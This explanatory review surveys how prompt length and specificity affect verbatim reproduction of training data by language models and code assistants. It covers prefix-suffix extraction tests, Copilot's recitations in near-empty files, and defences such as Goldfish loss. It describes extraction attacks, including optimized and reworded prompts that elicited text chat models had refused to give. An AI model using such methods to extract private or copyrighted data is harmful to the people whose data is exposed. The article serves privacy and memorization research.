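# How prompt context length and specificity affect a language model's reproduction of training data

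## How reproduction of training data is tested

Most of what a language model writes does not appear in its training data, but sometimes it outputs a passage from that data word for word, such as a software licence or a private person's name and phone number. This is commonly called regurgitation. A plainer term is reproduction, which covers any output that repeats training text verbatim or nearly so, whatever the cause. Reproduction is a privacy problem when the text is personal and a possible copyright problem when somebody owns it.

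Two well-known findings about when language models reproduce training data seem to conflict. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports that models prompted with the opening of a training document produced the exact continuation about twice as often from a long opening as from a short one. GitHub (2021) found nearly the reverse with Copilot, its coding assistant, which mostly quoted known code at the beginning of a file, when it had little to work from. GitHub (2023) repeated the observation for empty and nearly empty files. Whether these findings really conflict depends on what each group counted as a quotation and what it meant by "context".

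### From next-token prediction to the prefix-suffix test

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. Its context is everything it receives before it starts to write. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, a decoding rule picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt always gives the same output. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, often after discarding all but the 40 most probable, so the output varies between runs.

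Training adjusts a language model to assign higher probability to its training text. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, pointed out that a model would do this best by memorizing which token follows every prefix in the data. Real models fall far short of that because the datasets are enormous, but they come close for some passages.

The standard test gives a model the start of a passage from its training data and checks whether it produces the rest. Carlini and colleagues (2022) use a made-up example in which the training data contains the sequence "My phone number is 555-6789". The tester prompts the model with "My phone number is" and decodes greedily, taking the most likely token at each step. If the model outputs "555-6789", the number is extractable with four words of context.

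The tester takes a 100-token passage from the training data and uses the first 50 tokens, the prefix, as the prompt. The other 50 are the suffix, which the model should produce if it has memorized the passage. The model generates 50 tokens greedily, choosing the most likely token at each step, and the tester counts a success only if all 50 match the suffix. The reproduction rate is the share of successes over thousands of passages. To study the effect of length, Carlini and colleagues kept the 50-token suffix and lengthened the prefix, up to 450 tokens. Every prompt is a matching prompt, meaning a verbatim prefix from the training data. According to Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, this greedy test is the standard metric in research and in the reports that developers publish with new models.

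### Why fifty tokens

A short match proves little, since any competent model can finish a stock phrase. Carlini and colleagues used a length of 50 tokens, which averaged 127 characters, or 25 words, in their dataset. That is fewer words than 50 tokens of ordinary prose would hold, presumably because the dataset contains a lot of code. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, also used 50 tokens, and counted an extraction as successful only if the output contained a span of at least that length that occurs word for word in the training data. To choose this threshold, they looked for accidental overlaps with news articles written after the creation of the largest training dataset they used, found none longer than 25 tokens apart from direct quotations, and doubled that figure to be safe.

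Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how shorter suffixes increase false positives. They tested OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training period and 5,000 from entries dated after its cutoff. The newer passages served as non-members, text that should not have been in the training data. With 10-token suffixes, the model completed 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the non-members, so about a quarter of the apparent recall was ordinary prediction. With 50-token suffixes, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% came from a single passage that turned out to be in the training data.

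The 50-token convention doesn't suit studies of personal data, because phone numbers and email addresses are much shorter than that. A long match also doesn't prove memorization, since a model can easily continue a list of consecutive numbers to any length. Some studies use 32 tokens for both the prompt and the continuation, which makes their rates hard to compare with those of other studies.

### Which prompts count

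The prefix-suffix test requires the training document, which an attacker usually does not have. Nasr and colleagues therefore distinguish discoverable from extractable memorization. A suffix is discoverably memorized if the model produces it when prompted with its true prefix. A training example is extractably memorized if an adversary without access to the training data can construct a prompt that makes the model produce it. Discoverable extraction gives an upper bound on what an attacker might extract, and actual attacks give a lower bound.

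Papers use different terms for the same property. Nasr and colleagues call it "discoverable", the 2022 paper called it "extractable with k tokens of context", and a survey, *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), calls it "k-extractable". A reader who finds a claim that some share of the data is "extractable" therefore has to check who supplied the prompt.

A test that counts text as memorized if some prompt elicits it must also limit which prompts are allowed. The definition that Carlini and colleagues proposed in 2020 allowed any prefix, and they noticed that a model told to repeat a sentence will repeat it, which would make every sentence extractable. They therefore used only short prefixes. Cooper and colleagues (2026) show that a subtler version of the problem remains. An earlier method searched for an optimized prompt that elicits a target quotation, and counted the quotation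 as memorized if the prompt was shorter than the quotation. Using this method, Cooper and colleagues got Llama 2 13B to produce the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line about missing the shots you don't take. They then got it to produce a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in the 2026 NBA Finals, after the model's training had ended. The model may well have memorized Gretzky's line, but success with this method is not evidence that it did.

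### One try or many

Greedy decoding gives one answer per prompt, whereas people who use a model normally get sampled output and can ask again. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, replaced the yes-or-no result with a probability. For a prefix followed by the suffix tokens $s_1, \dots, s_k$, it is the product of the probabilities that the model gives each correct token in turn:

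$$p = \prod_{t=1}^{k} P(s_t \mid \text{prefix}, s_1, \dots, s_{t-1})$$

If the phone number in the earlier example, "555-6789", were three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.4 and 0.9, a user who samples would get the right number about one time in three (0.9 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.324) and would have an 86% chance of getting it at least once in five tries. But if a wrong token had probability 0.5 at the second position, greedy decoding would choose that token, and the standard test would count the number as not memorized.

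Greedy decoding can miss text that a model would sometimes reproduce under sampling. Hayes and colleagues found that Pythia 12B, an open research model, got the first 36 tokens of one suffix right under greedy decoding but missed the 37th, where the correct token ranked second. Under sampling, the whole suffix had a probability of 16.2%, or about one success in six tries. Calculating this probability needs no sampling, because a single pass over the known text gives the probability of every token. On 10,000 emails from the Enron collection, the greedy test extracted 1.3% from the smaller Pythia 2.8B, while unlimited sampling would eventually extract 9.04%. The greedy rate can also overstate extraction when a user samples only a few times. If an email counts as extracted when the user has at least even odds of seeing it, the sampled rate takes more than 17 tries per email to reach the greedy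 rate.

The probability of generating a whole suffix is the product of its token probabilities, so it falls quickly with length. If each token in a 50-token suffix has a 90% chance, the full suffix is reproduced only about 0.5% of the time. In their 2025 study of books, Cooper and colleagues counted a suffix as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%, or one success in a thousand tries. For 50 tokens, that requires an average of about 87% per token.

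Memorization means information about a particular passage held in the model, beyond what general knowledge of language would predict. Even a passage the model is very unlikely to generate can therefore count as memorized, if comparable unseen text is less likely still. For *The Da Vinci Code* and Llama 3.1 70B, Cooper and colleagues set the threshold using a newer book by the same author. By that standard the model had memorized 68.5% of the novel, but only 12.3% would appear verbatim within 100,000 attempts per passage. A passage at the threshold would take some $3 \times 10^{21}$ attempts. They propose to reserve "extractable memorization" for text that meets the threshold and also appears within a realistic number of queries. This rule seems sensible, though it excludes a large amount of memorized text that users are unlikely to see.

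### One right answer, or any match at all

The test described so far compares the output with one particular suffix, so it misses cases where the model reproduces a different training document that contains the same prompt. When Carlini and colleagues instead searched their whole dataset for the prompt and output together, they found a match for 32.6% of the passages that occurred about 100 times, compared with 15.8% when they accepted only the true continuation.

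Searching all of a model's training data for its output requires the complete data and an index that can look up any string in it. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, built such indexes for three models, the largest of which takes up 52 terabytes. Some tests can't be done without this search, such as those that prompt a model with nothing or with only the word "The", because there is no specific true continuation to compare the output with.

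Percentages from different studies are hard to compare because they can measure different things. A prefix-suffix rate is the share of tested training passages that the model completes. A search of free output gives the share of the model's generations that are copies. This second figure can be high even if the model repeats the same few texts many times. It also includes trivial matches such as "Thank you!", though counting only long matches removes most of them.

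Which passages a model reproduces depends heavily on how many times each one occurs in the training data. A popular licence may appear in hundreds of thousands of files and a private phone number in one. Random samples contain almost no heavily repeated passages, so Carlini and colleagues grouped passages by number of copies, for example 6 to 8 or 724 to 861, and drew 1,000 from each group. Their main percentages therefore show how reproduction changes with the number of copies and prompt length, not how much of the whole dataset a model can reproduce. The method of counting copies also varies between studies. In a 2020 paper, Carlini and colleagues counted the documents that contain a string, so a name repeated fifty times on one web page counted once.

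### What "context" can mean

Once the measurements are chosen, most of the remaining difficulty comes from the term "context". Context can vary in at least four ways, and an experiment that changes one often changes another.

The prefix-suffix test varies how much matching text the prompt contains, such as 50 or 450 tokens of a training document, always quoted verbatim.

Context length can mean how much text of any kind the model has before it. Sparse prompts have the least, such as no prompt at all, a single common word, a near-empty file, or only the formatting tokens of a chat. A long source file in Copilot has far more, but most of it is the programmer's own work and matches nothing in the training data. As the file grows, the context becomes less like any document Copilot was trained on, whereas a longer matching prefix contains more of one. The two findings that seem to conflict differ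 in whether the added text matches the training data.

Specificity can also mean how closely the prompt describes the target. Barmina and colleagues compared generic prompts, which were everyday sentences, with specific ones taken from unseen sources close in subject to the training data. Neither kind can contain training text, because the comparison would then become a prefix test. This precaution was necessary because 826 of 2,000 everyday English sentences appeared whole in one model's training data.

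With personal data a prompt can come closer still and give away part of the answer. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, measure this as the longest string that prompt and target share, divided by the length of the target. They tried to recover email addresses and phone numbers from the 100 tokens before them in the training data, from a template that names the owner, and from a bare request to list some addresses. (They call only the last of these "extractable", which gives that word one more meaning.)

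Finally, context can mean the other text around a prompt. A chat assistant often receives instructions and retrieved documents along with the user's words. In *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026), Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues kept the prefix and suffix fixed and put a related document, an irrelevant one or nothing before the prefix. They compared the probability the model gave the suffix in each case.

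Researchers have drawn three different conclusions about context from such tests. Carlini and colleagues conclude that a model has memorized more training text than short prompts reveal, and that longer matching prompts bring out more of it. GitHub concludes that a model quotes when the prompt provides little context, and that it then produces a memorized default, usually a passage that appears in very many files. Luo and colleagues doubt that much of the apparent leakage of personal data is memorization, since a model given a person's name can often infer their email address from the usual format of such addresses.

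## The case that longer matching prompts reveal more

A longer prompt matches fewer documents. Suppose the same 20 tokens open a hundred different web pages in a model's training data. A model that has learned all hundred will spread its prediction over their continuations, and greedy decoding can produce at most one of them. If the tester adds the next 50 tokens, and those occur on only one page, the prompt now matches only that page. The model had already learned the page's text, but the shorter prompt didn't specify which page to continue. If this is right, tests with short prompts undercount what a model has memorized, and testers can correct this by quoting more of the document.

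### The GPT-Neo experiment

Carlini and colleagues measured the effect in 2022 on GPT-Neo, a family of open models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They ran the prefix-suffix test on about half a million sequences from the models' training data, the Pile, which is a public collection of 825 gigabytes of books, web pages and code. The 6-billion-parameter model completed 33% of the sequences exactly when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450.

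The rise was log-linear, meaning each doubling of the prompt's length added about the same amount, roughly ten percentage points based on the two figures. Going from 200 to 400 tokens therefore adds about as much as going from 50 to 100. The paper's introduction describes extraction as "orders of magnitude" easier with longer context, which seems overstated, since the rate doubled.

Carlini and colleagues call this the discoverability phenomenon, meaning that some memorization becomes apparent only under certain conditions, such as when the prompt is long enough. The model is the same at 50 tokens and at 450, so the longer prompt reveals more of the text it had already memorized. They also ruled out another explanation, that long sequences are unusual texts which a model memorizes more easily. They compared sequences of 100 to 500 tokens that all occurred equally often in the data. At any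 prompt length, the reproduction rates for short and long sequences were nearly identical.

### Recall or better prediction

A longer prompt helps a model predict any text, including text it has never seen. To measure this effect, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which was trained on a different web dataset. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the sequences, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. The sequences GPT-2 completed were mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases. Most of GPT-Neo's completions therefore depended on its training on the Pile.

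The 40% comes from the balanced sample, in which heavily repeated passages are far more common than in the Pile itself. When the researchers instead drew 100,000 sequences uniformly at random and used prompts of 950 tokens, the 6-billion-parameter model completed only 7% of them, the smallest GPT-Neo 4%, and the largest GPT-2 2%. From this they estimated that at least 1% of the Pile is extractable from the largest model but not from GPT-2. The attack on GPT-2 in their 2020 paper had found far less, identifying only about 600 memorized examples in 40 gigabytes of training data. The comparison is loose because the models and datasets differ, but the gap shows how much having the training text helps a tester.

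In the uniform sample, GPT-2 was nearly twice as accurate on 1,000-token sequences as on 100-token ones, even though it had not trained on the Pile. So part of the gain from longer prompts comes from better prediction rather than memorization.

Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, tried to separate the two without a second model. If a model completes "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe", the name may be likely only because it is a common placeholder. They therefore compare the probability of a suffix $s$ after its own prefix $p$ with its average probability after 5,000 prefixes drawn at random from the training data:

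$$\frac{P(s \mid p)}{P(s)}$$

A passage counts as memorized only if the suffix is reasonably likely after its true prefix and this ratio exceeds a threshold. The threshold is set separately for each model, using suffixes known to be easy to predict. In the largest Llama and OPT models tested (two families of open models), 55% to 90% of the sequences that the usual test would call memorized failed this test. Failures were most common among four-token names. About 40% failed even in a set of passages that each occur only once in the Pile.

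Even with this correction, more passages passed the test as Tiwari and colleagues lengthened the prefix to as much as 400 tokens, and the gain was larger for 50-token suffixes than for names. The ratio removes suffixes that are likely after almost any prefix, but not those that are predictable from their own particular prefix, such as the next entries in a numbered list. The comparison with GPT-2 catches such cases, so I'd give it more weight.

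### Two conclusions for privacy

Carlini and colleagues concluded that anyone auditing a model for privacy probably has to prompt it with its own training data, since no known technique finds the rarer memorized text without a lot of context. They also concluded that a company selling access to a model could reduce the risk of extraction by limiting prompt length, at least until someone develops stronger attacks. When extracting the next 50 tokens requires an exact 100-token quotation, an attacker will usually not have it, and an ordinary user is unlikely to type it by accident.

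GitHub's 2021 study of Copilot has been cited as evidence that longer matching prompts reveal more, because it is said to show that most memorized output follows long code excerpts very similar to the training data. That description is hard to reconcile with GitHub's observation that Copilot quoted mostly at the beginning of files.

### Later tests of prompt length

The GPT-Neo percentages are now mostly of historical interest. They come from small models trained on data with many duplicates, and even the 2022 paper shows that they transfer poorly to other models. Carlini and colleagues also tested OPT models of up to 66 billion parameters, which were trained on a deduplicated dataset that overlaps with the Pile. The trends looked similar, but the largest OPT model memorized a smaller share of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model. Careful data curation or a slight change in the mix of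 data could explain this, but the researchers could not tell which without OPT's training data.

T5, a model trained to fill in deleted words, reproduced little of its training data. The test gave it 85% of a sequence and asked for the missing 15%. Among sequences that occurred 100 times in the training data, a T5 model with 3 billion parameters restored 3.5% perfectly, while a GPT-Neo model of about the same size completed 53.6% from 150 tokens of context. Evidently, a lot of matching text is not enough if the model has learned a task other than continuing text.

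Studies of ordinary text-continuing models have generally found that longer prompts reveal more training data. In *A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models*, Chen, Han and Miyao (2024) tested Pythia models of 70 million to 12 billion parameters on all 146 million rows of their training data, a deduplicated version of the Pile. Even with duplicates removed, the number of continuations that the models reproduced in full rose almost exponentially with the length of the context, and more steeply in larger models.

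This curve is exponential and steepens as prompts grow, whereas the log-linear curve from 2022 flattens. The most likely reason is that the two studies measure different things. The 2022 rate starts at 33% on heavily repeated passages, which leaves it limited room to grow, while the newer count covers a whole deduplicated dataset and starts close to zero.

Perhaps the cleanest test comes from More, Ganesh and Farnadi (2025), in *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks*. They drew 100,000 training sequences of 2,049 tokens and prompted for the 50 tokens just after each sequence's midpoint. They lengthened the prompt by adding earlier tokens, so the target stayed the same. On average, longer prompts, up to 500 tokens, extracted more from Pythia 6.9B, and results for OLMo 7B were similar. In late 2026, Satvaty and colleagues reported that lengthening the prefix from 32 to 128 tokens also made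 the true suffix more probable in three other models.

Longer prompts extract more text on average, but some passages come out only with a shorter prompt. More and colleagues call this "churn", a term for cases where a change that improves a system overall makes some individual results worse. When they counted a passage as extracted if any of ten prompt lengths produced it, the extraction rate was noticeably higher than for the 500-token prompt alone. An attacker who has 500 tokens of a document can also try every shorter version of that prompt without needing any more information.

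Cutting tokens off a genuine prefix adds no information about the suffix, so the objection that any text will come out with enough attempts is weak here. More and colleagues answer the objection by citing earlier work, which found that testers could not extract text a model had not learned, even by optimizing the prompt. The Jalen Brunson quotation shows that optimized prompts can sometimes extract such text.

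### Where a short prefix does best

In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) report a more serious limit on the rule. They trained models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters from scratch on 83 billion tokens, about 2% of which came from Project Gutenberg, a library of public-domain books. They planted book passages in this data, each appearing a set number of times, from 1 to 128. Every passage was 8,192 tokens long and exactly filled the model's context window, so its first token was always in the first position.

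The main measure was ROUGE-L, the length of the longest sequence of tokens that the output and the true suffix share in the same order, with gaps allowed, divided by the suffix's length. Two unrelated book passages score about 0.18. When the prefix came from the very start of a passage, the smaller models scored lower as the prefix grew, while the 8-billion-parameter model scored high at every prefix length. Given the first 50 tokens, that model reproduced the next 8,000 exactly for 248 of the passages it was trained on 128 times.

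Recall dropped sharply when the prefix started even 64 or 128 tokens into the passage. All three models then needed longer prefixes, and even the longest did not restore recall to its level when the prefix began at the start of the passage. Xu and colleagues conclude that a model uses the earliest tokens in its context window as an anchor for retrieving the rest. To test whether the anchor was the special marker that opens each document, they retrained the smallest model with the marker hidden. Recall from the start of the passage barely changed, so the opening words are enough to serve as the anchor.

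This may not be a pure effect of prompt length, because their target is whatever follows the prefix. That is tokens 51 to 550 for a 50-token prefix and tokens 5,001 to 5,500 for a 5,000-token prefix. Some of the decline in the smaller models may therefore reflect text that is harder to recall because it lies deeper in the passage. More and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing the target. Their prompts also all begin more than 500 tokens into a training sequence, and Xu and colleagues likewise found that longer prefixes help in that situation. Chen and colleagues prompted from the first token of each row and still found that longer contexts revealed more, so the exception may require passages that occur many times.

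These results weaken the case for limiting prompt length. If a text is common in the training data and its opening is well known, 50 tokens may be all an attacker needs. Each token the model gets right also becomes part of its context, so the matching text keeps growing after the user's prompt ends. By More and colleagues' accounting, the compute an attack needs rises with the square of the prompt length. With the same total compute, they extracted more from a well-chosen mix of attacks using shorter prompts, smaller models or earlier versions of a model than from the single most compute-intensive attack.

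### Prompts other than the true prefix

To extract training data from a base model, a prompt mostly has to quote the original exactly. When More and colleagues masked or deleted random tokens in their prompts, extraction fell severely even with a small amount of noise. Yet a few passages came out only when the prompt was altered in this way, or when the researchers put a string of random characters in front of it.

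Post-trained models have learned to answer requests, not just to continue text. Kassem, Mahmoud and colleagues (2024), in *Alpaca against Vicuna*, looked for instructions that would reveal more than the true prefix does. GPT-4 first turned a training passage into an instruction. Zephyr 7B then wrote 24 rewordings, the researchers kept the best one, and the process ran for three rounds. The score rewarded overlap between the target model's output and the true suffix. It penalized overlap between the prompt and the suffix, since otherwise the winning prompt would contain the answer and a request to repeat it.

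On post-trained models, this method produced 23.7% more overlap with the training data than the true prefix did. For example, on 500-token samples of GitHub code, Tulu 7B, a post-trained version of Llama, had an average ROUGE-L score of 0.247 with the true prefix and 0.363 with this method.

These scores are far below what recitation would produce. ROUGE-L allows gaps between matching words, and many of the scores on books and web text lie between 0.20 and 0.24, not far above the 0.18 that Xu and colleagues measured for unrelated passages with a different setup. Kassem and colleagues ran a control in which their method scored 0.233 on books in the training data and 0.167 on books outside it, so about 70% of the overlap appeared without any memorization of the book. The default instruction was also based on the whole passage, including the suffix, so it could hint at the content without sharing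 its wording. A version that used only the prefix did about as well, which reduces this worry but doesn't remove it.

The experiment shows that a raw prefix can be a poor prompt for a chat model. When the researchers gave GPT-4 and GPT-4o the openings of 300 passages from the Harry Potter books, the models refused 13.65% and 26.19% of the time, but they refused none of the rewritten instructions. An audit that used only true prefixes would partly measure refusals. The advice to audit with training data still holds, since Kassem and colleagues also needed that data to write their prompts, but the exact prefix is not always the best prompt. They warn that their result does not mean post-trained models regurgitate more than base models, only that the right instructions reveal more regurgitation in post-trained models.

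### A model trained not to recite

Longer prompts can only bring out text that training has stored. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Swiss AI Initiative, describes what happens when developers try to prevent the storing. They trained models of 8 and 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens with a method called Goldfish loss, which leaves some tokens out of the learning objective:

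$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i=1}^{L} G_i \log P(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Here $x_i$ is the token at position $i$ of a sequence of $L$ tokens, and $x_{<i}$ is everything before it. $G_i$ is 0 for a token that training skips and 1 otherwise, and $|G|$ is the number of tokens that remain. The developers skipped about 2% of tokens. A calculation on the preceding 50 tokens determines which ones, so training skips the same tokens every time an identical passage recurs. To reproduce 500 tokens of a passage, a model therefore has to predict about ten that it never learned from that passage.

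To test the method, the developers planted Gutenberg passages in the training data up to 128 times each, as Xu and colleagues had done, and prompted the models with prefixes of 50 to 5,000 tokens. The average ROUGE-L score for 500-token suffixes stayed at about 0.18 in both models, whatever the prefix length or number of repetitions. The longest unbroken match averaged about 1% of the suffix, or five or six tokens. Greedy decoding often sent the models into repetitive loops, which alone could have lowered the scores, but sampled output was varied and scored no higher.

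It is hard to say how much of this is due to Goldfish loss, because the developers did not train an otherwise identical 70-billion-parameter model without it. Some of the protection may come from dilution, since the planted passages made up a far smaller share of 15 trillion tokens than of the 83 billion in the earlier experiment.

Despite the protection, 22 of the 10,672 planted passages scored 0.7 or higher, all of them from canonical works such as Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems, the Bible and the US Constitution. Copies of these texts also occur across the web with slightly different line breaks and spacing. Even a one-token difference changes which tokens training skips, so the models could learn from one copy the words skipped in another.

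## The case that near-empty files make code models quote

Copilot quoted most when a programmer had just opened a new file, which gave it almost nothing to continue. The evidence comes mainly from a small 2021 study by Albert Ziegler, a machine learning engineer at GitHub. Later experiments with other code models also found a great deal of copying when there was no prompt, but they suggest a different reason, which is that programmers put the same text at the top of many files.

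### How GitHub counted quotations

Nearly 300 employees used Copilot in their daily work during an internal trial. Ziegler collected the 453,780 Python suggestions it had made to them by 7 May 2021, which covered 396 user weeks. A user week is a calendar week in which one person used Copilot to write Python.

An automatic filter kept a suggestion if it shared a run of at least 60 "words" with the training data. Brackets and punctuation marks each counted as a word, and spaces and line breaks did not count. An average line of code has ten such words, so the threshold was about six lines. Code that the programmer had already typed counted towards the 60, because Copilot might have helped to write it. A short suggestion could therefore pass if it completed a common snippet.

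The filter kept 473 suggestions, about one in a thousand. Ziegler sorted these by hand, with some help from other developers. He dropped 288 that nearly repeated another hit, such as when a programmer typed a comment and Copilot offered almost the same code again. Of the remaining 185, he set aside 144 that he did not consider quotations: long repetitive sequences, standard lists such as the prime numbers or the Greek alphabet, and common code that leaves little choice in how to write it. He judged the last 41 to be recitations, which is one for every ten user weeks (95% confidence interval: 7 to 13 weeks), or one in about 11,000 suggestions.

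Much like GPT-2 in the GPT-Neo experiment, the hand sorting removed text that a model could produce without having memorized a particular passage. The sorting depends on judgement, though. The labellers flagged 34 cases as uncertain, and someone who counted all 185 cases as recitations would report four and a half times as many.

### Why the quotations came early in a file

Each of the 41 recitations occurred in at least 10 different files of the training data, and 35 of them in more than 100. The model behind Copilot was trained on each file only once, so Ziegler reasoned that it could memorize a snippet only if many files contained it. In the most extreme case, Copilot began an empty file with the GNU General Public License, a software licence that appeared in its training data more than 700,000 times.

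Duplication explains which code Copilot can recite, and Ziegler used context to explain when it does so. As a file grows, it becomes more distinctive, and so do Copilot's suggestions. At the beginning, nothing in the file indicates what the program is for, so a memorized passage may be the most probable continuation. A modest amount of context can have the same effect if it is generic enough. In one such case, Copilot reproduced coursework for a robotics class almost verbatim. Several variations of that coursework exist in public code.

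GitHub made the same point in 2023 when it announced code referencing, a feature that compares each suggestion and about 150 characters of surrounding code against an index of all public code on the site. The company "almost never" saw matches inside existing applications, but saw them far more often in empty or nearly empty files. It did not give separate rates for the two situations, though its earlier research suggested that fewer than 1% of suggestions match public code. The matching code frequently appeared in dozens or hundreds of repositories.

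### A citation that reverses the finding

Carlini and colleagues describe Ziegler's study as showing that Copilot rarely emits memorized code in ordinary use, and that most memorization appears only after "long code excerpts that are very similar to the training data". Ziegler did find that recitation is rare, but he does not link it to long excerpts anywhere. He wrote that Copilot mostly quotes "code that everybody quotes, typically at the beginning of a file".

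Two details may have caused the confusion, though neither shows where most recitation occurs. The overlap filter counted the programmer's own code, so some hits followed text that matched the training data. Ziegler also opens with a demonstration in which he deliberately steered Copilot into reciting a well-known text.

The error does not affect the GPT-Neo measurements, which come from a separate experiment. It matters more for the accompanying advice that a company could reduce extraction by limiting prompt length. After the Copilot trial, GitHub instead set a minimum amount of file content, so the later version would not have shown some of the recitations that Ziegler counted. A limit on prompt length hinders an attacker who already has part of a document, but it does not help a programmer with an empty file, whom GitHub's minimum protects.

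### How much 41 cases can show

Forty-one cases are enough to establish that recitation was rare, but too few to show much about how it varied with file length, type of code or programmer. They also come from an early version of one product, and the company that sells it collected and labelled them. Ziegler published the matching passages, with the number of files containing each and a link to an example. For privacy reasons, he withheld the code the programmers had typed, apart from an indication of its length. Outsiders can therefore check whether the contexts were short, but not whether they were generic.

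The trial's participants were GitHub and Microsoft developers, who presumably worked mostly on their own companies' code, so the trial also could not show how Copilot behaves when a long context comes from a public repository.

A further difficulty is that boilerplate, such as licences and import lines, appears at the top of files in both the training data and new work. When Copilot fills an empty file with a licence, it may simply be predicting correctly what usually comes first. The empty file would then act like a very short prompt that matches the start of hundreds of thousands of training files. That would fit Xu and colleagues' finding that models recall a passage best from its very start. Ziegler's data cannot separate this explanation from his own, because almost every short context in the trial was also the start of a file.

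### Code models with no prompt at all

Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling Memorization in Code Models*, come closer to separating them. They used CodeParrot, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters and a public training set of about 5 million Python files. They gave it only the token that marks the start of a text and had it write 20,000 outputs of up to 512 tokens. They counted a passage as memorized if at least six lines were identical to training code.

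The outputs contained 40,125 different memorized passages, and on average about 57% of the outputs included at least one. GitHub's filter had a similar threshold and caught one suggestion in a thousand. The gap is in the direction Ziegler would expect, but much of it must come from other differences. CodeParrot is a different model, and a 512-token output has far more room for a copy than a typical suggestion does.

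Yang and colleagues also prompted CodeParrot. One set of prompts consisted of function definitions from files the model had not seen in training, which is close to how programmers use an assistant. Another consisted of the memorized passages that appeared most often in the unprompted output, which were licence text. For each method they drew 381 memorized passages and sorted them by content, allowing a passage to fall into several categories.

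| Content of the copied passages | No prompt | Function definition | Licence text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence and copyright notices | 216 | 222 | 150 |
| Import statements | 129 | 112 | 211 |
| Method calls | 25 | 60 | 30 |
| Exception handling | 9 | 32 | 11 |
| All code logic | 239 | 304 | 330 |

When prompted with a licence, CodeParrot generated what normally follows one, and import statements rose from 129 to 211. When prompted with a function definition, it copied more of what goes inside functions but about as many licences as before. Yang and colleagues explain that the model finished the function and then wrote licences and imports, much as if a new file had begun. The content of the copies therefore depends heavily on which part of a file the model is generating, and a licence can appear well after a specific prompt.

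The table shows only what the copied passages contained. It does not compare the rate of copying with a function definition to the rate with no prompt, so it cannot show whether a lack of context increases copying.

Yang and colleagues agree with Ziegler about duplication. How often a passage occurred in the training data correlated strongly with how often CodeParrot produced it (a rank correlation of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement). Passages still recurred after CodeParrot's developers removed exact duplicate files, because different files can carry the same licence.

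Common licences dominate a small sample, but the variety in larger samples is harder to reconcile with the idea that a model without context falls back on a few famous texts. When the researchers sampled 10 million outputs, they found more than 8 million distinct memorized passages, although each additional batch added fewer new ones. Among the 20,000 unprompted outputs, a scanning tool also found 914 email addresses and 25 keys that matched the training data exactly.

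### Code models given a true prefix

In the prefix-suffix test, longer prefixes help code models reproduce training data too. Al-Kaswan, Izadi and van Deursen (2023), in *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code*, took 150-token passages from Python files with at least five copies on GitHub. They kept 1,000 passages whose last 50 tokens the model CodeGen-2B-Mono produced exactly from the preceding 100. They then repeated the test, prompting with only the last 50 of those 100 tokens.

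When the prefix was halved to 50 tokens, the same model completed only 30% of the passages it had recited from 100 tokens, with the same targets and greedy decoding. The drop is somewhat exaggerated, because the test left out any passage that the model could recite only from the shorter prompt. The study's best result, 47% from a 16-billion-parameter version of CodeGen, is also a share of passages that a smaller model could already recite, so it is weak evidence about code in general.

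The 16-billion-parameter model completed 93 of the 135 passages (69%) that consisted mainly of dictionaries or other stored data, compared with 44% of passages of ordinary program logic. Al-Kaswan and colleagues suggest that stored data is dense and hard to generalize from, so a model has to memorize it.

In *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?*, Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi (2025) tested StarCoder2, an open family of code models, on Java passages with more than three copies in its training data. The largest version, with 15 billion parameters, completed 45.5% of the passages from 100 tokens and 54.9% from 250. After the researchers fine-tuned it (trained it further) on 20,000 other Java files, these figures fell to 15.5% and 23.5%.

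Fine-tuning reduced the reproduction of licences fastest. In the 3-billion-parameter version, the share of licence passages the model reproduced fell from 69% to 6%, while the share for stored data fell from 76% to 19%. If this holds for other models, a fine-tuned product may recite fewer licences than its base model, and tests on the base model would overstate how often the product recites them.

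Salerno and colleagues also tested the models on passages from the 20,000 new files before fine-tuning, which provides a control. They had filtered these files to exclude close copies of the earlier training data. On passages that occurred more than three times in the new files, the largest model already completed 30% when given 100 tokens. Subtracting the reported gains from the fine-tuned rate puts the figure for 250 tokens at about 41%. After fine-tuning, the model completed 61% from 100 tokens and 89% from 250. So about 11 of the 28 points that the longer prefix added after fine-tuning also appeared in a model that had not yet trained on those files.

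Salerno and colleagues offer two explanations: some of the code had slipped through the filter, and Java is highly repetitive. Either way, exact completion of a much-repeated Java passage is weak evidence that a model learned it from one particular dataset. The problem nearly disappears for passages that occurred only once in the new files, of which the model completed about 2% before fine-tuning and 7.5% after.

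In *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation*, Catal, Rani and Gall (2025) avoided the overlap with earlier training by fine-tuning only on repositories newer than the models. They too found most memorization in frequent, highly predictable snippets. Differential privacy, a training method that adds noise to limit any single example's influence on the model, reduced memorization for every type of snippet and largely preserved the models' ability to write working code.

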